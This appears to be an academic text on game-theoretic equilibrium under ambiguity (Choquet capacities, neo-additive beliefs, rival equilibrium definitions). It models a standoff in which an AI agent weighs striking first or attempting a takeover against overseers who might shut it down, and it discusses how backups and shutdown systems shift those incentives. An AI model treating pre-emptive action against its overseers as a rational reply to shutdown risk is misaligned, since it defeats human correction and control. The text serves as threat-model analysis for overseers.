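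Neo-additive beliefs also fit the rule that puts a weight α on the worst case and the rest on the best. The set of probabilities contains every p with p(A) ≥ (1 − γ − λ) · π(A) for all A, and α equals γ/(γ + λ). The total γ + λ measures how much ambiguity the player perceives, and α measures the player's attitude to it. Eichberger and Kelsey compared several models of ambiguity and found that this was the only one whose foundations in Savage's framework separated perceived ambiguity from attitude to it. Many papers write δ for γ + λ, but the meaning of α varies. It is the share of pessimism in Eichberger and Kelsey's paper and the share of optimism in a 2008 version of the paper by Eichberger and colleagues.

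### Dow and Werlang's definition

Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, defined equilibrium for two players whose beliefs are capacities. (Knightian uncertainty is another name for ambiguity.) Their definition has four steps:

1. Each player holds a convex capacity over the other player's actions.
2. Each player computes the Choquet value of every action open to them. The actions with the highest value are the player's best replies to that belief.
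3. The support of a belief is a smallest set of actions such that the player has a belief of 0 that the opponent will choose anything outside it.
4. The two beliefs form an equilibrium if every action in the support of one player's belief is a best reply for the other player, given what that other player believes.

The equilibrium is a pair of beliefs, and the players' actions follow from those beliefs. If both capacities are ordinary probability distributions, the fourth step is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, with mixed strategies interpreted as beliefs.

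The third step avoids a problem with a definition that may seem more natural, where the support is the smallest set in which the player believes fully. Rothe (2010) explains in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games* that this definition would not narrow anything down. A player with general doubts is certain only that the opponent will do something, so the set would contain every action.

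A drawback of Dow and Werlang's choice is that it implies an odd notion of knowledge. A player can give a belief of 0 to the opponent striking and still not be certain that the opponent won't. Dow and Werlang describe such players as lacking logical omniscience, which means, as Rothe explains it, that they don't draw all the logical conclusions of what they know. This could be realistic for a player facing an unfamiliar opponent. Another drawback is that the support may not be unique. If a player is completely ignorant and gives every set of actions short of the whole a belief of 0, any single action is a support. Neo-additive capacities with λ = 0 and γ below 1 avoid this problem because their support is the set of actions to which π gives positive probability.

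### A check in the mutual-fear game

In the mutual-fear game, restraint pays 4 if the other side shows restraint and −9 if it strikes, while striking pays 3 and 0. Suppose, as an illustration, that each side has a pessimism weight of 0.05 and no optimism, and that each expects the other to show restraint. The values are

restraint: 0.05 × (−9) + 0.95 × 4 = 3.35

striking: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.85.

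Restraint is the best reply for both sides, and it is the only action in the support of each side's belief. The fourth step therefore holds, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

Eichberger and colleagues describe a convenient way to find the other equilibria. They replace each payoff with the value the action would have if the player expected that column for certain, and then look for Nash equilibria of the adjusted game. The mutual-fear game is symmetric, so one table is enough for both players.

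| Value to a side with γ = 0.05 | Expects restraint | Expects a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3.35 | −9 |
| Strikes | 2.85 | 0 |

Mutual strikes are still an equilibrium, since 0 is more than −9. It is also an equilibrium for each side to believe that the other will strike with probability 1/19, or about 5 percent, compared with 10 percent in the game without ambiguity. This probability, π, is lower because half of the suspicion needed to make a side indifferent now comes from γ.

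A small amount of ambiguity has therefore changed the values but not which pairs of actions are stable. It also gives no reason to expect the peaceful equilibrium rather than the violent one.

The concept can also predict behaviour that does not occur in any Nash equilibrium. If the newcomer selling ice cream is sure in principle that the rival will go to the beach but has a pessimism weight of 0.5, the park is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 40 = 26 and the beach is worth 30 in every case. Both sellers go to the beach, as they did when the newcomer looked only at the worst case. A fully confident newcomer could never justify going to the beach, because that would make sense only if the rival might choose the park, which is a dominated choice for the rival. Dow and Werlang's 1993 working paper of the same title makes this point with a different example, in which maxmin play is an equilibrium even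 though ordinary strategic reasoning rules it out.

### How an unexpected action still matters

In the peaceful equilibrium neither side expects a strike, but the possibility of one still lowers the value of restraint from 4 to 3.35, because the formula includes the worst payoff even when π gives it zero probability. Eichberger and Kelsey interpret actions outside the support as ones that a player considers unlikely but cannot rule out. The player may doubt that the opponent is rational, or may be unsure of having understood the game. Both doubts would be reasonable in a standoff with an AI agent, and a player can have either one without a particular theory of what an irrational opponent would do.

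But this makes the results depend on which actions the model includes. Suppose the overseers had a third option that nobody expected them to use, such as a desperate measure that would give a restrained agent a payoff of −100 and a striking agent 0. With γ = 0.05, the agent would value restraint at 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2 and striking at 2.85. It would strike because of an action that no one expects. Anyone applying the concept therefore has to decide, without guidance from the theory, which remote possibilities a player would take seriously.

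*Equilibrium under Ambiguity (EUA) for Belief Functions* (Dominiak and Eichberger, 2016) uses a more flexible kind of belief, called a belief function, which spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of the opponent's actions. Weight on a single action works like a probability. Weight on a larger set represents a belief that the opponent will choose something from that set, when the player can't divide that belief among the individual actions. A pessimist multiplies each weight by the worst payoff within its set and adds up the results. The agent in the last example could put its 0.05 of doubt on the set containing only restraint and an ordinary strike, and the value of restraint would return to 3.35.

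Dominiak and Eichberger show that the equilibrium can depend on which efforts the doubt covers, using a game in which two players each choose an effort of 1, 2 or 3. Each gets twice the lower of the two efforts, minus their own. Without ambiguity, any matching pair of efforts is a Nash equilibrium. If the players are pure pessimists and put more than half their weight on the set of all three efforts, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 1. If they instead put more than half on the set containing 2 and 3, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 2. In experiments with games of this type, players often began with an intermediate effort, which doubt covering every effort would not explain.

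### More than two players

*Non-additive beliefs and game theory* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 1994) extends Dow and Werlang's definition to any finite number of players. Each player has a capacity over combinations of the other players' actions, and every combination in the capacity's support must consist of best replies. A later version appeared as *Non-additive beliefs and strategic equilibria* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2000).

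Games with more than two players add two complications. A player may believe that the opponents' choices are correlated, and two players may disagree about what a third will do. Nash equilibrium excludes both possibilities because it assumes that players randomise independently and that everyone knows how they do so. The extended definition permits both unless the analyst adds conditions. The independence condition requires a player's belief in a combination of actions to equal the product of that player's beliefs in each action. The consistency condition requires any two players to hold the same belief about a third.

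When a player's beliefs about the others are independent, its doubts about them accumulate. In an example from the 1994 paper, several communities must each decide whether to make an effort to prevent pollution, and the least careful one determines the result. Making the effort has a payoff of 2 if every other community does so and 0 otherwise, while not making it has a payoff of 1. Each community has confidence c in each of the others, where c is 1 − γ in the notation used here. With n communities, the belief that all the others will make the effort is at most cⁿ⁻¹, so making it can be worthwhile only if 2cⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1. If c is 0.9, at most seven communities can sustain the effort. Any doubt, however small, makes cooperation fail once there are enough communities.

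The same arithmetic applies when the agent in the mutual-fear game faces ten groups instead of one united overseer. The agent can still show restraint with a γ of up to 10 percent about a single overseer, but only up to about 1 percent about each of ten groups if a strike by any of them would be equally bad.

### Adding optimism

The definitions so far assume convex capacities, and so ambiguity aversion. Eichberger and Kelsey found that they could not simply drop this assumption, because optimism causes problems for the notion of support. Suppose each side in the mutual-fear game expects restraint, with γ = 0.05 and λ = 0.03. The belief in restraint is 0.03 + 0.92 = 0.95, and the belief in a strike is 0.03 + 0 = 0.03. On Dow and Werlang's definition, the support would now include striking because the belief in it is positive, even though the player's expectations have not changed. The 0.03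 comes from a general tendency to give extra weight to the best outcome, whichever action leads to it.

Eichberger and Kelsey's solution is to separate a player's belief from the player's attitude before looking for the support. They use capacities of the form

v = α · μ + (1 − α) · μ*,

where μ is convex and μ*(A) = 1 − μ(not A). For the newcomer selling ice cream, μ gives the beach 0.7 and the park 0, while μ* gives the beach 1 and the park 0.3. One contains the lowest probabilities in the core and the other the highest, so both carry the same information. The Choquet value is α times the lowest expected payoff over the core of μ plus 1 − α times the highest. Neo-additive capacities are a special case.

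They then define the support using μ alone. It contains the actions to which every probability distribution in the core gives a positive probability. For a neo-additive capacity, these are the actions to which π gives a positive probability. An Equilibrium under Ambiguity is a list of beliefs, one for each player, in which every support is non-empty and contains only best replies. Other researchers define the support differently, which can change the predictions.

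### What the theory takes as given

The analyst supplies the payoffs and each player's γ and λ, and solves for π. Eichberger and Kelsey treat a player's attitude to ambiguity as a personal trait, much as economists treat risk aversion. Fixing the amount of doubt in advance is also practical because, as they show in their 1994 paper, if players can have any degree of confidence, even a game with two actions per player can have a continuum of equilibria, including some whose outcomes no Nash equilibrium would produce.

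Solving for π requires each side to know the other's preferences, including the other's γ and λ. Players use these preferences and the structure of the game to work out what the opponent will do. To predict that the agent will show restraint, the overseers need to know both what it wants and how pessimistic it is. The equilibrium concept lets them doubt the prediction afterwards, but still assumes that it is correct. This assumption is the hardest to defend in a standoff with an AI system whose goals people cannot observe. If the overseers have no idea what the agent wants, a larger γ would not fully capture their problem.

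The solution also predicts behaviour less precisely than a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium does. Players choose definite actions and do not randomise. If a support contains two actions, both are best replies, and the opponent might choose either. In the deterrence game, where the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, all four combinations of actions can occur in the corresponding equilibrium under ambiguity. The value of π for a takeover attempt therefore measures what the overseers expect and does not forecast how often agents would attempt a takeover.

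### Whether an equilibrium always exists

A definition of equilibrium is of little use if some games have no equilibrium under it. Dow and Werlang proved that two-player games have an equilibrium for any given degree of uncertainty. Coimbra-Lisboa (2004) points out that their result covers doubt that is equally strong about every event, and that Marinacci later allowed the strength of doubt to vary between events, using a different definition of support.

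For neo-additive beliefs without optimism, Eichberger and Kelsey gave a short proof in 1994 that an equilibrium exists for any number of players. They add to each payoff γ/(1 − γ) times the worst payoff of the player's own action. This produces an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, possibly in mixed strategies. Discounting the mixed strategies by each player's lack of confidence turns them into beliefs that form an equilibrium of the original game. With γ = 0.05, the adjusted payoffs match the mutual-fear payoffs in the table above, apart from a common factor of 0.95.

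The usual proofs that an equilibrium exists can fail when players are optimistic. They use fixed-point theorems to show that in some combination of choices, each player's choice is a best reply to the others'. The standard theorem requires that if two choices are both best replies, every mixture of them is too. This holds for pessimists, because they like to hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, however, a pure optimist who considers every mix of black and yellow possible values a bet on either colour at 2/3 and a coin toss between the two bets at only 1/3. Since any mixture of the two bets is worse than either bet alone, a small change in beliefs can make the optimist switch from one bet to the other, skipping the mixture where an equilibrium would have been.

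Eichberger and Kelsey avoided fixed-point theorems of this kind by restricting the games they considered. They assumed that each player's actions can be ordered from lowest to highest, that everyone benefits when others choose higher actions, and that a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the rest. Players' replies therefore move in the same direction, so if everyone starts from the highest action and repeatedly responds to the others, the choices can only go down. With finitely many actions, they must eventually settle.

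The mutual-fear game fits these conditions if restraint counts as the higher action. When one side shows restraint, the other is better off, and its advantage from restraint over striking rises from −9 to 1. The deterrence game does not fit them, because a relaxed posture makes a takeover attempt more attractive to the agent, while an attempt makes a relaxed posture less attractive to the overseers. This opposition remains however the actions are ordered.

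Dominiak and Eichberger's proof covers both games. They fix the weights on sets of two or more actions and solve only for the weights on single actions. Each action's value is then linear in those weights, which is enough to apply a fixed-point theorem. The mixtures in their proof describe what one player believes about another. No player has to evaluate a hedge, so an optimist's dislike of hedging doesn't invalidate the proof. The result holds for any finite game and any degree of optimism or pessimism, provided some weight remains for single actions.

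Hartmann and Kelsey later proved a still more general result for players whose beliefs are sets of probabilities of any shape. They start from the idea that the amount of ambiguity depends on a set's size and shape but not on its position. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls. Someone who knows that at least 20 are white and at least 40 are black faces as much ambiguity as someone who knows that at least 10 are white and at least 50 are black, because either way the colour of 40 balls is unknown. Hartmann and Kelsey therefore keep the set's size and shape fixed and move it until it fits an equilibrium.

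In the mutual-fear game with γ = 0.05, the set is an interval of strike probabilities that is 0.05 wide. At its lowest position, the interval runs from 0 to 0.05 and its support is restraint. At its highest, it runs from 0.95 to 1 and its support is a strike. Each position in between corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the two actions, so a fixed-point theorem can be applied to positions instead of choices. The proof requires the support to be non-empty, which excludes complete ignorance, because an interval from 0 to 1 cannot move.

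### What happens as the doubt disappears

With two players and no ambiguity, an equilibrium under ambiguity is a Nash equilibrium. Eichberger and Kelsey also proved that if beliefs are independent and consistent, any sequence of equilibria in which the ambiguity shrinks to zero converges to a Nash equilibrium. Both conditions hold automatically in two-player games. When confidence is low enough, every equilibrium consists of maxmin play. The concept thus connects Nash equilibrium with the earlier theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which was built on maxmin choices.

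The deterrence game illustrates the convergence. With no optimism and the same small γ on both sides, the mixed equilibrium has these expectations:

| γ | Agent's expectation that overseers are forceful | Overseers' expectation of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 32.7% | 8.2% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 9.1% |

For both sides, γ plus the discounted expectation always equals the Nash probability, one third or one eleventh. As γ falls, the discounted expectation must rise to keep the total the same.

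The converse does not hold, because some Nash equilibria have no equilibrium under ambiguity near them. Eichberger and Kelsey's 1994 paper gives an example with two actions for each player. The first action yields 1 if the opponent also chooses it and 0 otherwise. The second yields −1 if the opponent chooses the first and 0 if the opponent also chooses the second. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player would gain by switching alone. But a player who expects the second action with any degree of pessimism γ > 0 would value the first at 0 and the second at −γ, and would switch. This happens because the two actions have different worst payoffs. If the −1 were 0, the worst payoffs would be equal and the equilibrium would remain under any amount of pessimism.

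## Rival definitions of equilibrium and why they predict differently

At a pessimism weight of 0.05, mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the mutual-fear game, but each side still worries about a strike it does not expect. Economists disagree about whether this worry makes sense. An opponent that expects restraint would be making a mistake by striking, and a player who knows its payoffs and beliefs can work that out. Some definitions of equilibrium allow a player to fear such mistakes and others do not, mostly because they use different definitions of the support of a belief.

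### Four versions of the support

Dow and Werlang define a support as a smallest set of actions such that the actions outside it together have a capacity of 0. In 2000 Marinacci proposed a simpler rule, under which the support contains every action whose own capacity is positive. In 2002 Ryan started from sets of probability distributions and distinguished two supports. The weak support, which matches the one Eichberger and Kelsey use, is the intersection of the distributions' supports. The strong support is their union, so it contains every action that has a positive probability under at least one distribution.

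The table applies these rules to one side's beliefs in the mutual-fear game.

| Support | Expects restraint, γ = 0.05 | Completely ignorant | Expects restraint, γ = 0.05, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow and Werlang | restraint | either action alone | both actions |
| Marinacci | restraint | empty | both actions |
| Intersection | restraint | empty | restraint |
| Union | both actions | both actions | both actions |

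Eichberger and Kelsey prove that Marinacci's support and the intersection coincide for convex capacities, and that Dow and Werlang's support matches them whenever it is unique. They use the intersection partly for this reason. So for pessimistic players with moderate doubts, the choice that matters is between the intersection and the union.

### Why the union leads back to Nash equilibrium

*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1995) assumes that players follow the maxmin rule. It defines the support of a player's beliefs as the union of the supports of all the distributions in that player's set. Every action in this union must be a best reply for the other player.

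With γ = 0.05, a side that expects restraint considers strike probabilities from 0 to 0.05. Some of these probabilities are positive, and striking is not a best reply for the other side, so this pair of beliefs is not an equilibrium under Lo's definition. The peaceful equilibrium exists only if each side is certain that the other will hold back. The only equilibria with any doubt are those in which the highest strike probability that each side considers is exactly 1/10. Both sides are then indifferent between striking and holding back, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

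Lo proves a similar result for every two-player game. Each player's set of distributions contains one under which the player's best achievable payoff is lowest. By a minimax theorem, any strategy that is optimal against the whole set is also optimal against this distribution. Every strategy in the distribution's support belongs to the union, so it is a best reply for the other player. Two such distributions, one for each player, therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and someone who saw only what the players did could not tell whether they were averse to ambiguity.

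Lo defends the restriction on the grounds that a player who knows the opponent's beliefs can work out the opponent's best replies and should ignore the opponent's other strategies. Lo also wants to isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion by changing the players' attitude to uncertainty while keeping their knowledge of each other close to what Nash equilibrium assumes. If players also begin to doubt each other's reasoning, any departure from Nash equilibrium could come from that doubt rather than from ambiguity aversion.

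Ambiguity about the outside world can still matter under Lo's definition. Lo shows this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff from a lone defection depends on an unknown move by nature. In an adaptation with illustrative payoffs, each side gets 5 from peace, 3 from mutual attack, and 0 if it is attacked and does not fight back. A lone attacker gets 10 if its technology turns out to be superior and 2 otherwise. If r is the probability that the agent's technology is superior, a lone attack is worth 2 + 8r to the agent and 10 − 8r to the overseers. If both are ambiguity-neutral and agree on r, they cannot both prefer peace, because the agent prefers it only when r is below 3/8 and the overseers only when r is above 5/8. But if each side considers every r from 0.3 to 0.7 possible and goes by the worst case, each values a lone attack at 4.4, less than the 5 from peace. Peace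 then becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack remains one.

### Reasons to fear a mistake

The usual reply to Lo is that a player may not be sure the opponent is rational. Rothe builds an equilibrium concept on this doubt. Each player assigns probability ε to the opponent being irrational, holds an ordinary probabilistic belief about what a rational opponent would do, and assumes the worst about an irrational one. Each action therefore has the same value as it would for a player with neo-additive beliefs, γ = ε and no optimism. With ε = 0.05, the peaceful equilibrium of the mutual-fear game reappears, along with the fear. The weight on the worst case is now the probability that the opponent is irrational, and Rothe does not need to define the support of a capacity.

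In one of Rothe's examples, a player can take 0 for certain or choose a risky action that yields 1 if the opponent chooses A and −99 if the opponent chooses B. A strictly dominates B for the opponent, so under standard reasoning the player should choose the risky action. A player who doubts the opponent's rationality should choose it only if ε is at most 1/100.

Rothe measures the robustness of a Nash equilibrium by the largest ε at which it is still an equilibrium. In the mutual-fear game, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium up to ε = 0.1, and mutual strikes remain one at any ε. The mixed equilibria of both example games have a robustness of zero. Each player's two actions have different worst payoffs, so the players' probabilities must shift as soon as there is any doubt.

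Rothe argues that choosing a particular probability distribution for an irrational opponent's actions, instead of assuming the worst case, would be arbitrary. If an irrational agent is assumed equally likely to take any action, a takeover attempt in the deterrence game has a probability of 1/2. If the model listed two equivalent ways of making the attempt, the probability would rise to 2/3. The worst case stays the same however many copies of an action the model contains. Rothe admits that relying on the worst case is "rather crude", but sees no better option without a theory of irrational behaviour. Engineers who had studied how a system tends to fail might have better information to work from.

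Overseers could also misread the agent's goals. An action that looks like a blunder in their payoff table could be a best reply under the agent's actual payoffs. Eichberger and Kelsey's interpretation also covers this case, because they allow that a player may have misunderstood the game.

In the mutual-fear game, striking is the best reply for a side that expects a strike. So each side can be sure of the other's rationality and payoffs and still fear a strike, because it does not know what the other expects. Lo's definition excludes this fear only by assuming that each side knows the other's beliefs.

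### What common belief in rationality allows

Players have common belief in rationality if each is rational, believes the others are, believes that they believe this, and so on. Dominiak and Schipper (2019), in *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, work out what such players might do when their beliefs are capacities. They first remove every action that is not a best reply to any capacity. They then rule out capacities under which a removed action could affect a player's choice, remove any action that is no longer a best reply to a remaining capacity, and repeat until no more actions can be removed. The actions that survive are called Choquet rationalizable.

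In the mutual-fear game, both actions survive for both sides. A small fear of a strike is therefore compatible with common belief in rationality, though not with Lo's definition. But common belief in rationality does not predict whether there will be peace. It also rules out no actions in the deterrence game, where each action is a best reply to something the other side might do.

Dominiak and Schipper find that ambiguity aversion can enlarge the set of rationalizable actions. Suppose an agent can attack either of two sites, and the overseers can guard only one. An attack is worth 4 if the site is unguarded and 0 otherwise, and waiting is worth 1.5. The overseers want to guard whichever site the agent attacks. An ambiguity-neutral agent never waits, because whatever probabilities it assigns to the overseers' choice, at least one attack has at least a 0.5 chance of success and is therefore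 worth at least 2. An ambiguity-averse agent whose belief that each site is unguarded is only 0.3 values either attack at 1.2, so it waits.

Ambiguity-loving players have the same rationalizable actions as players with ordinary probabilities if the ambiguity-loving group includes players with no doubt about the probabilities. If they must all have some doubt, the set of rationalizable actions can shrink. Suppose waiting were worth 2. An ambiguity-neutral agent that thought the odds were even could still wait, but an ambiguity-loving agent with any real doubt would value at least one of the attacks at more than 2, so it would not wait.

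Requiring players to have doubts can also leave the theory with no prediction. If striking dominates restraint for the agent, overseers who believe that it is rational must be certain that it will strike, so they cannot also have a γ of 0.05. Dominiak and Schipper give an example in which ambiguity-averse players must always have some doubt, and one of them has no rationalizable action. Analysts who fix γ in advance therefore assume that players keep some doubt about the opponent's rationality, at least in games where only one action would be rational.

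### When a coin toss helps

The agent in the last example could do better than waiting, which is worth 1.5, by tossing a coin to choose which site to attack. The attack would then succeed half the time whichever site the overseers guarded, so it would be worth 2 even in the worst case. Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, allows players to hedge in this way and shows that common knowledge of rationality then leaves ambiguity-averse players with the same strategies as standard players.

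In Klibanoff's definition of equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst case over a set of beliefs, and the set must contain the opponent's true strategy. As in Eichberger and Kelsey's concept, the extreme cases are Nash equilibrium and maxmin play. In the mutual-fear game, the true probability of a strike is 0 when both players hold back. A belief set of strike probabilities from 0 to 0.05 contains that value, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though each player has some doubt about the other.

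Klibanoff's definition also lets a player fear that its opponent will choose a dominated action. In one of his examples, a player abandons its Nash equilibrium action if its set of beliefs includes a probability of at least 1/53 that the opponent will choose a dominated one. He offers a stricter version that rules out such beliefs. Mutual restraint with doubt is also an equilibrium under the stricter version, because neither action in the mutual-fear game is dominated.

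Klibanoff and Lo both let players prefer a mixture to each of the actions in it, but the dispute over mixing does not affect the predictions for the two example games. Klibanoff shows that in a game with two actions per player, a player never strictly prefers to randomise if the same action by the opponent is worse for the player whichever action the player takes. Both sides meet this condition in both games. In the mutual-fear game, a strike lowers the other side's payoff whether that side strikes or not. In the deterrence game, a forceful posture is worse for the agent whatever it does, and a takeover attempt is worse for the overseers whatever their posture.

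Rothe's main definition averages the worst payoffs of the separate actions, so a coin toss between the two attacks is worth 0. A second definition takes the worst case of the average, which is 2. The difference would affect an agent choosing between sites, or overseers deciding which one to guard. Rothe thinks that only evidence about behaviour can settle which definition to use.

A practical objection to hedging with a coin is that once it lands, the player faces the same ambiguity as before and might want to toss it again. Klibanoff replies that someone who has already risked the other result may be content to follow this one, and that a player could also commit by giving instructions to someone else. Calford (2016), in *Mixed Strategies in Games with Ambiguity Averse Agents*, points out the opposite problem in experiments, where researchers can require subjects to report a single action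 but cannot stop them from randomising first. This matters because excluding mixed strategies can enlarge the set of equilibria.

### Deliberately ambiguous strategies

A player might also use a random device with unknown odds. In the Ellsberg games of Riedel and Sass, players can base their actions on a draw from an urn whose contents they have only partly disclosed. An equilibrium of such a game is a Nash equilibrium in these ambiguous strategies, which all the players know. Eichberger and Kelsey report that Riedel and Sass use an example to argue that deliberate ambiguity could explain some behaviour in laboratory experiments.

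In the equilibrium of the deterrence game, overseers would gain nothing by using such an urn to choose their posture. A maxmin agent judges both of its options by the highest possible chance of a forceful posture, and it is indifferent between them when that chance is one third, as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. If the urn also allowed lower chances, neither side's payoff would change.

This fits a broader result by Bade. Eichberger and Kelsey explain that she found no strategic advantage in deliberately creating ambiguity, but that her result assumes players agree about how ambiguous each strategy is. This assumption would fail if the overseers secretly knew what was in the urn. Only the agent would then be in doubt, and the overseers might gain from its caution.

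### Doubt about what the agent wants

In many standoffs the overseers' main doubt would be about the agent's goals. Game theorists represent such doubt by giving a player several possible types, each with its own payoffs. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2016), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, study players who do not know the probabilities of the types. Each player considers several distributions π over the types and gives them weights μ(π). An option a is then worth

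V(a) = Σ μ(π) · φ(Eₚᵢ[u(a)]), summed over every π considered,

where Eₚᵢ is the expected value under π. The function φ is increasing. If it is also concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, the player dislikes options whose expected value varies from one distribution to another. Economists call these smooth ambiguity preferences. If φ is a straight line, the player is ambiguity-neutral. An analyst can therefore change a player's attitude to ambiguity without changing its information.

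Suppose an agent may be fearful, with the payoffs of the mutual-fear game, or predatory, in which case it strikes no matter what the overseers do. The overseers give equal weight to two estimates of the chance that it is predatory, 2 percent and 16 percent. The table shows the value of each of the overseers' options if a fearful agent would show restraint. The last column uses φ(x) = −e⁻ˣ and converts the result into the certain payoff that the overseers would find equally attractive.

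| Overseers | 2% predatory | 16% predatory | Average | With ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3.74 | 1.92 | 2.83 | 2.46 |
| Strike | 2.94 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.71 |

Ambiguity-neutral overseers show restraint, and a fearful agent that knows this can do the same. Ambiguity-averse overseers strike because they are unsure of the agent's goals, and the value of restraint depends more than the value of striking does on which estimate of those goals is right. A fearful agent that knows this will strike too, so mutual strikes become the only equilibrium.

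Hanany and colleagues likewise give an example in which one player recognises that others are ambiguity-averse and changes its behaviour, producing play that could not occur in equilibrium if the others were ambiguity-neutral. They also show that a principal can gain by deliberately introducing ambiguity, in an example where its message to its agents depends on an ambiguous fact that doesn't affect anyone's payoffs.

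*Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* combines types with maxmin choice. Each player has a set of distributions, updates them when private information arrives, and may discard some of the updated distributions. The player then judges each action by its lowest expected payoff under those that remain.

A model with types suits overseers who can list the goals that training might have produced but cannot say how likely each one is. Unlike a pessimism weight on the agent's actions, it makes the agent's behaviour depend on its goals. But it assumes that the overseers know what each type would do, so if there is only one possible type, an equilibrium in the model of Hanany and colleagues is a Nash equilibrium. Their model therefore leaves out fear of a malfunction, and it cannot represent a goal missing from the list.

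### Matching the definition to the ignorance

Lo's definition fits a standoff in which each side understands the other and the ambiguity is about something else, such as whose weapons would work. Overseers would find it hard to understand an agent this well, because they would have to know what it expects of them. An agent that could read their policies and messages might come closer to understanding them.

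Rothe's definition fits best when the overseers are confident about the agent's goals but fear that it will malfunction. Eichberger and Kelsey's is more useful when the doubt has several sources or when a player may be optimistic. It also suits an agent that knows roughly what people want but has no record of how institutions respond to a takeover attempt. When each side is sure of the other's goals and rationality but not of what the other expects, Choquet rationalizability assumes the least, but it may not rule out any action.

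A model with types is suitable when the overseers don't know the agent's goals. An analyst could add a pessimism weight to cover malfunctions and goals that nobody has thought of, but would then have to choose that weight too. If the overseers could not list even a few plausible goals, they could still compare their own worst payoffs, which requires no knowledge of the agent's preferences. They would then strike in the mutual-fear game and take a forceful posture in the deterrence game, even if the agent wanted only to be left alone.

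## When ambiguity aversion leads to a first strike

In the mutual-fear game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when each side has a pessimism weight of 0.05. If either side's weight rises above 0.1, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium, even though both sides would still prefer peace.

### Solving the mutual-fear game

Consider a side that has a pessimism weight γ and no optimism, and that expects the other side to hold back. Restraint pays 4 if this expectation is right and −9 in the worst case, while striking pays 3 or 0. The two actions are worth

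restraint: 4(1 − γ) − 9γ = 4 − 13γ

striking: 3(1 − γ) = 3 − 3γ.

Restraint is a best reply only if γ is at most 1/10. Above that, the side strikes regardless of what it expects the other to do, because expecting a strike would make restraint even less attractive.

Suppose the overseers have a γ of 0.2 and the agent has no doubts at all. If the overseers expect restraint, they value holding back at 1.4 and striking at 2.4, so they strike. An agent that understands this expects −9 from restraint and 0 from striking, so it strikes too. One side's fear is therefore enough to start the conflict, and here it causes the strike that the overseers were afraid of. Any chance above 10 percent that the overseers are this fearful would give the agent reason to strike.

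Optimism does not raise the limit of 1/10, because a side that expects restraint already gives the best case, in which the other side holds back, all the weight left over from γ. Optimism does matter for a side that expects a strike. With no pessimism, that side values restraint at 4λ − 9(1 − λ) and striking at 3λ, so it holds back only if λ exceeds 9/10.

| Attitudes of the two sides | Stable outcomes in definite actions |
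|---|---|
| Both have γ ≤ 1/10 and λ ≤ 9/10 | Mutual restraint or mutual strikes |
| One has γ > 1/10, the other λ ≤ 9/10 | Mutual strikes |
| One has λ > 9/10, the other γ < 1/10 | Mutual restraint |
| One has γ > 1/10, the other λ > 9/10 | The fearful side strikes and the optimist holds back |

A side with λ above 9/10 would ignore almost any evidence of danger, and few people would want overseers like that. So ruling out war in this game takes extreme optimism, even though moderate pessimism can rule out peace.

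### What raises the threshold

Let m be what a side gives up by striking an opponent that would have held back, and let k be what it loses by holding back against an opponent that strikes. Restraint is a best reply to expected restraint as long as

γ ≤ m / (m + k).

In the mutual-fear game, m is 1 and k is 9. The table shows how the threshold changes when only the payoff from being struck first varies.

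| Payoff from being struck first | Highest γ compatible with restraint |
|---|---|
| −19 | 5% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −4 | 20% |
| −1 | 50% |

For the agent, this loss depends largely on what a shutdown involves. Deletion is permanent, but overseers who pause an agent and keep a copy can restart it if their suspicions turn out to be wrong. The overseers can reduce their own loss by keeping offline backups and enough trained staff to run essential systems without the agent.

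Ellsberg used a similar formula to study nuclear deterrence in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the year before he published his urn problem. He defined the Soviet Union's critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which it would be indifferent between waiting and striking. He assumed that a side that decides to strike always strikes first. On that assumption, striking would always be worth 3 in the mutual-fear game, and the critical risk would be 1/13.

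Ellsberg mainly recommended protecting America's retaliatory forces in ways that did not greatly improve its ability to strike first, such as putting missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union would gain less by attacking well-protected forces, so it would need to be surer of an American strike before it preferred to attack. The overseers' backups have the same effect on the agent. If backups reduced the agent's payoff for striking alone from 3 to 1, its threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent. Backups also make the overseers less afraid of the agent.

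Ellsberg's example of a bad choice was a plan to station unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would hardly deter one, but they would be dangerous to it if America fired first. Each side would so have more reason to strike early. A shutdown system that the agent could disable by acting first has the same defect. If such a system lowered the agent's payoff from being struck first to −19 and raised the overseers' payoff from a lone strike to 3.5, both thresholds would fall to about 5 percent.

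Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argues that states find it easier to cooperate when exploitation does its victim little harm, when defence has the advantage over offence, and when others can tell the two apart. Offline backups are recognisably defensive because nobody can use them to attack the agent, whereas the overseers could use an improved shutdown system for either defence or attack.

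### How each side's caution affects the other

The mutual-fear game has strategic complements because restraint, the higher action, becomes more attractive to one side when the other chooses it. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), which studies a simple bargaining game, finds that conflict has strategic complements when fighting does the two sides little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it has strategic substitutes, so a tougher stance by one side encourages the other to give way. A standoff that either side could settle within minutes, with little harm to itself, would have strategic complements.

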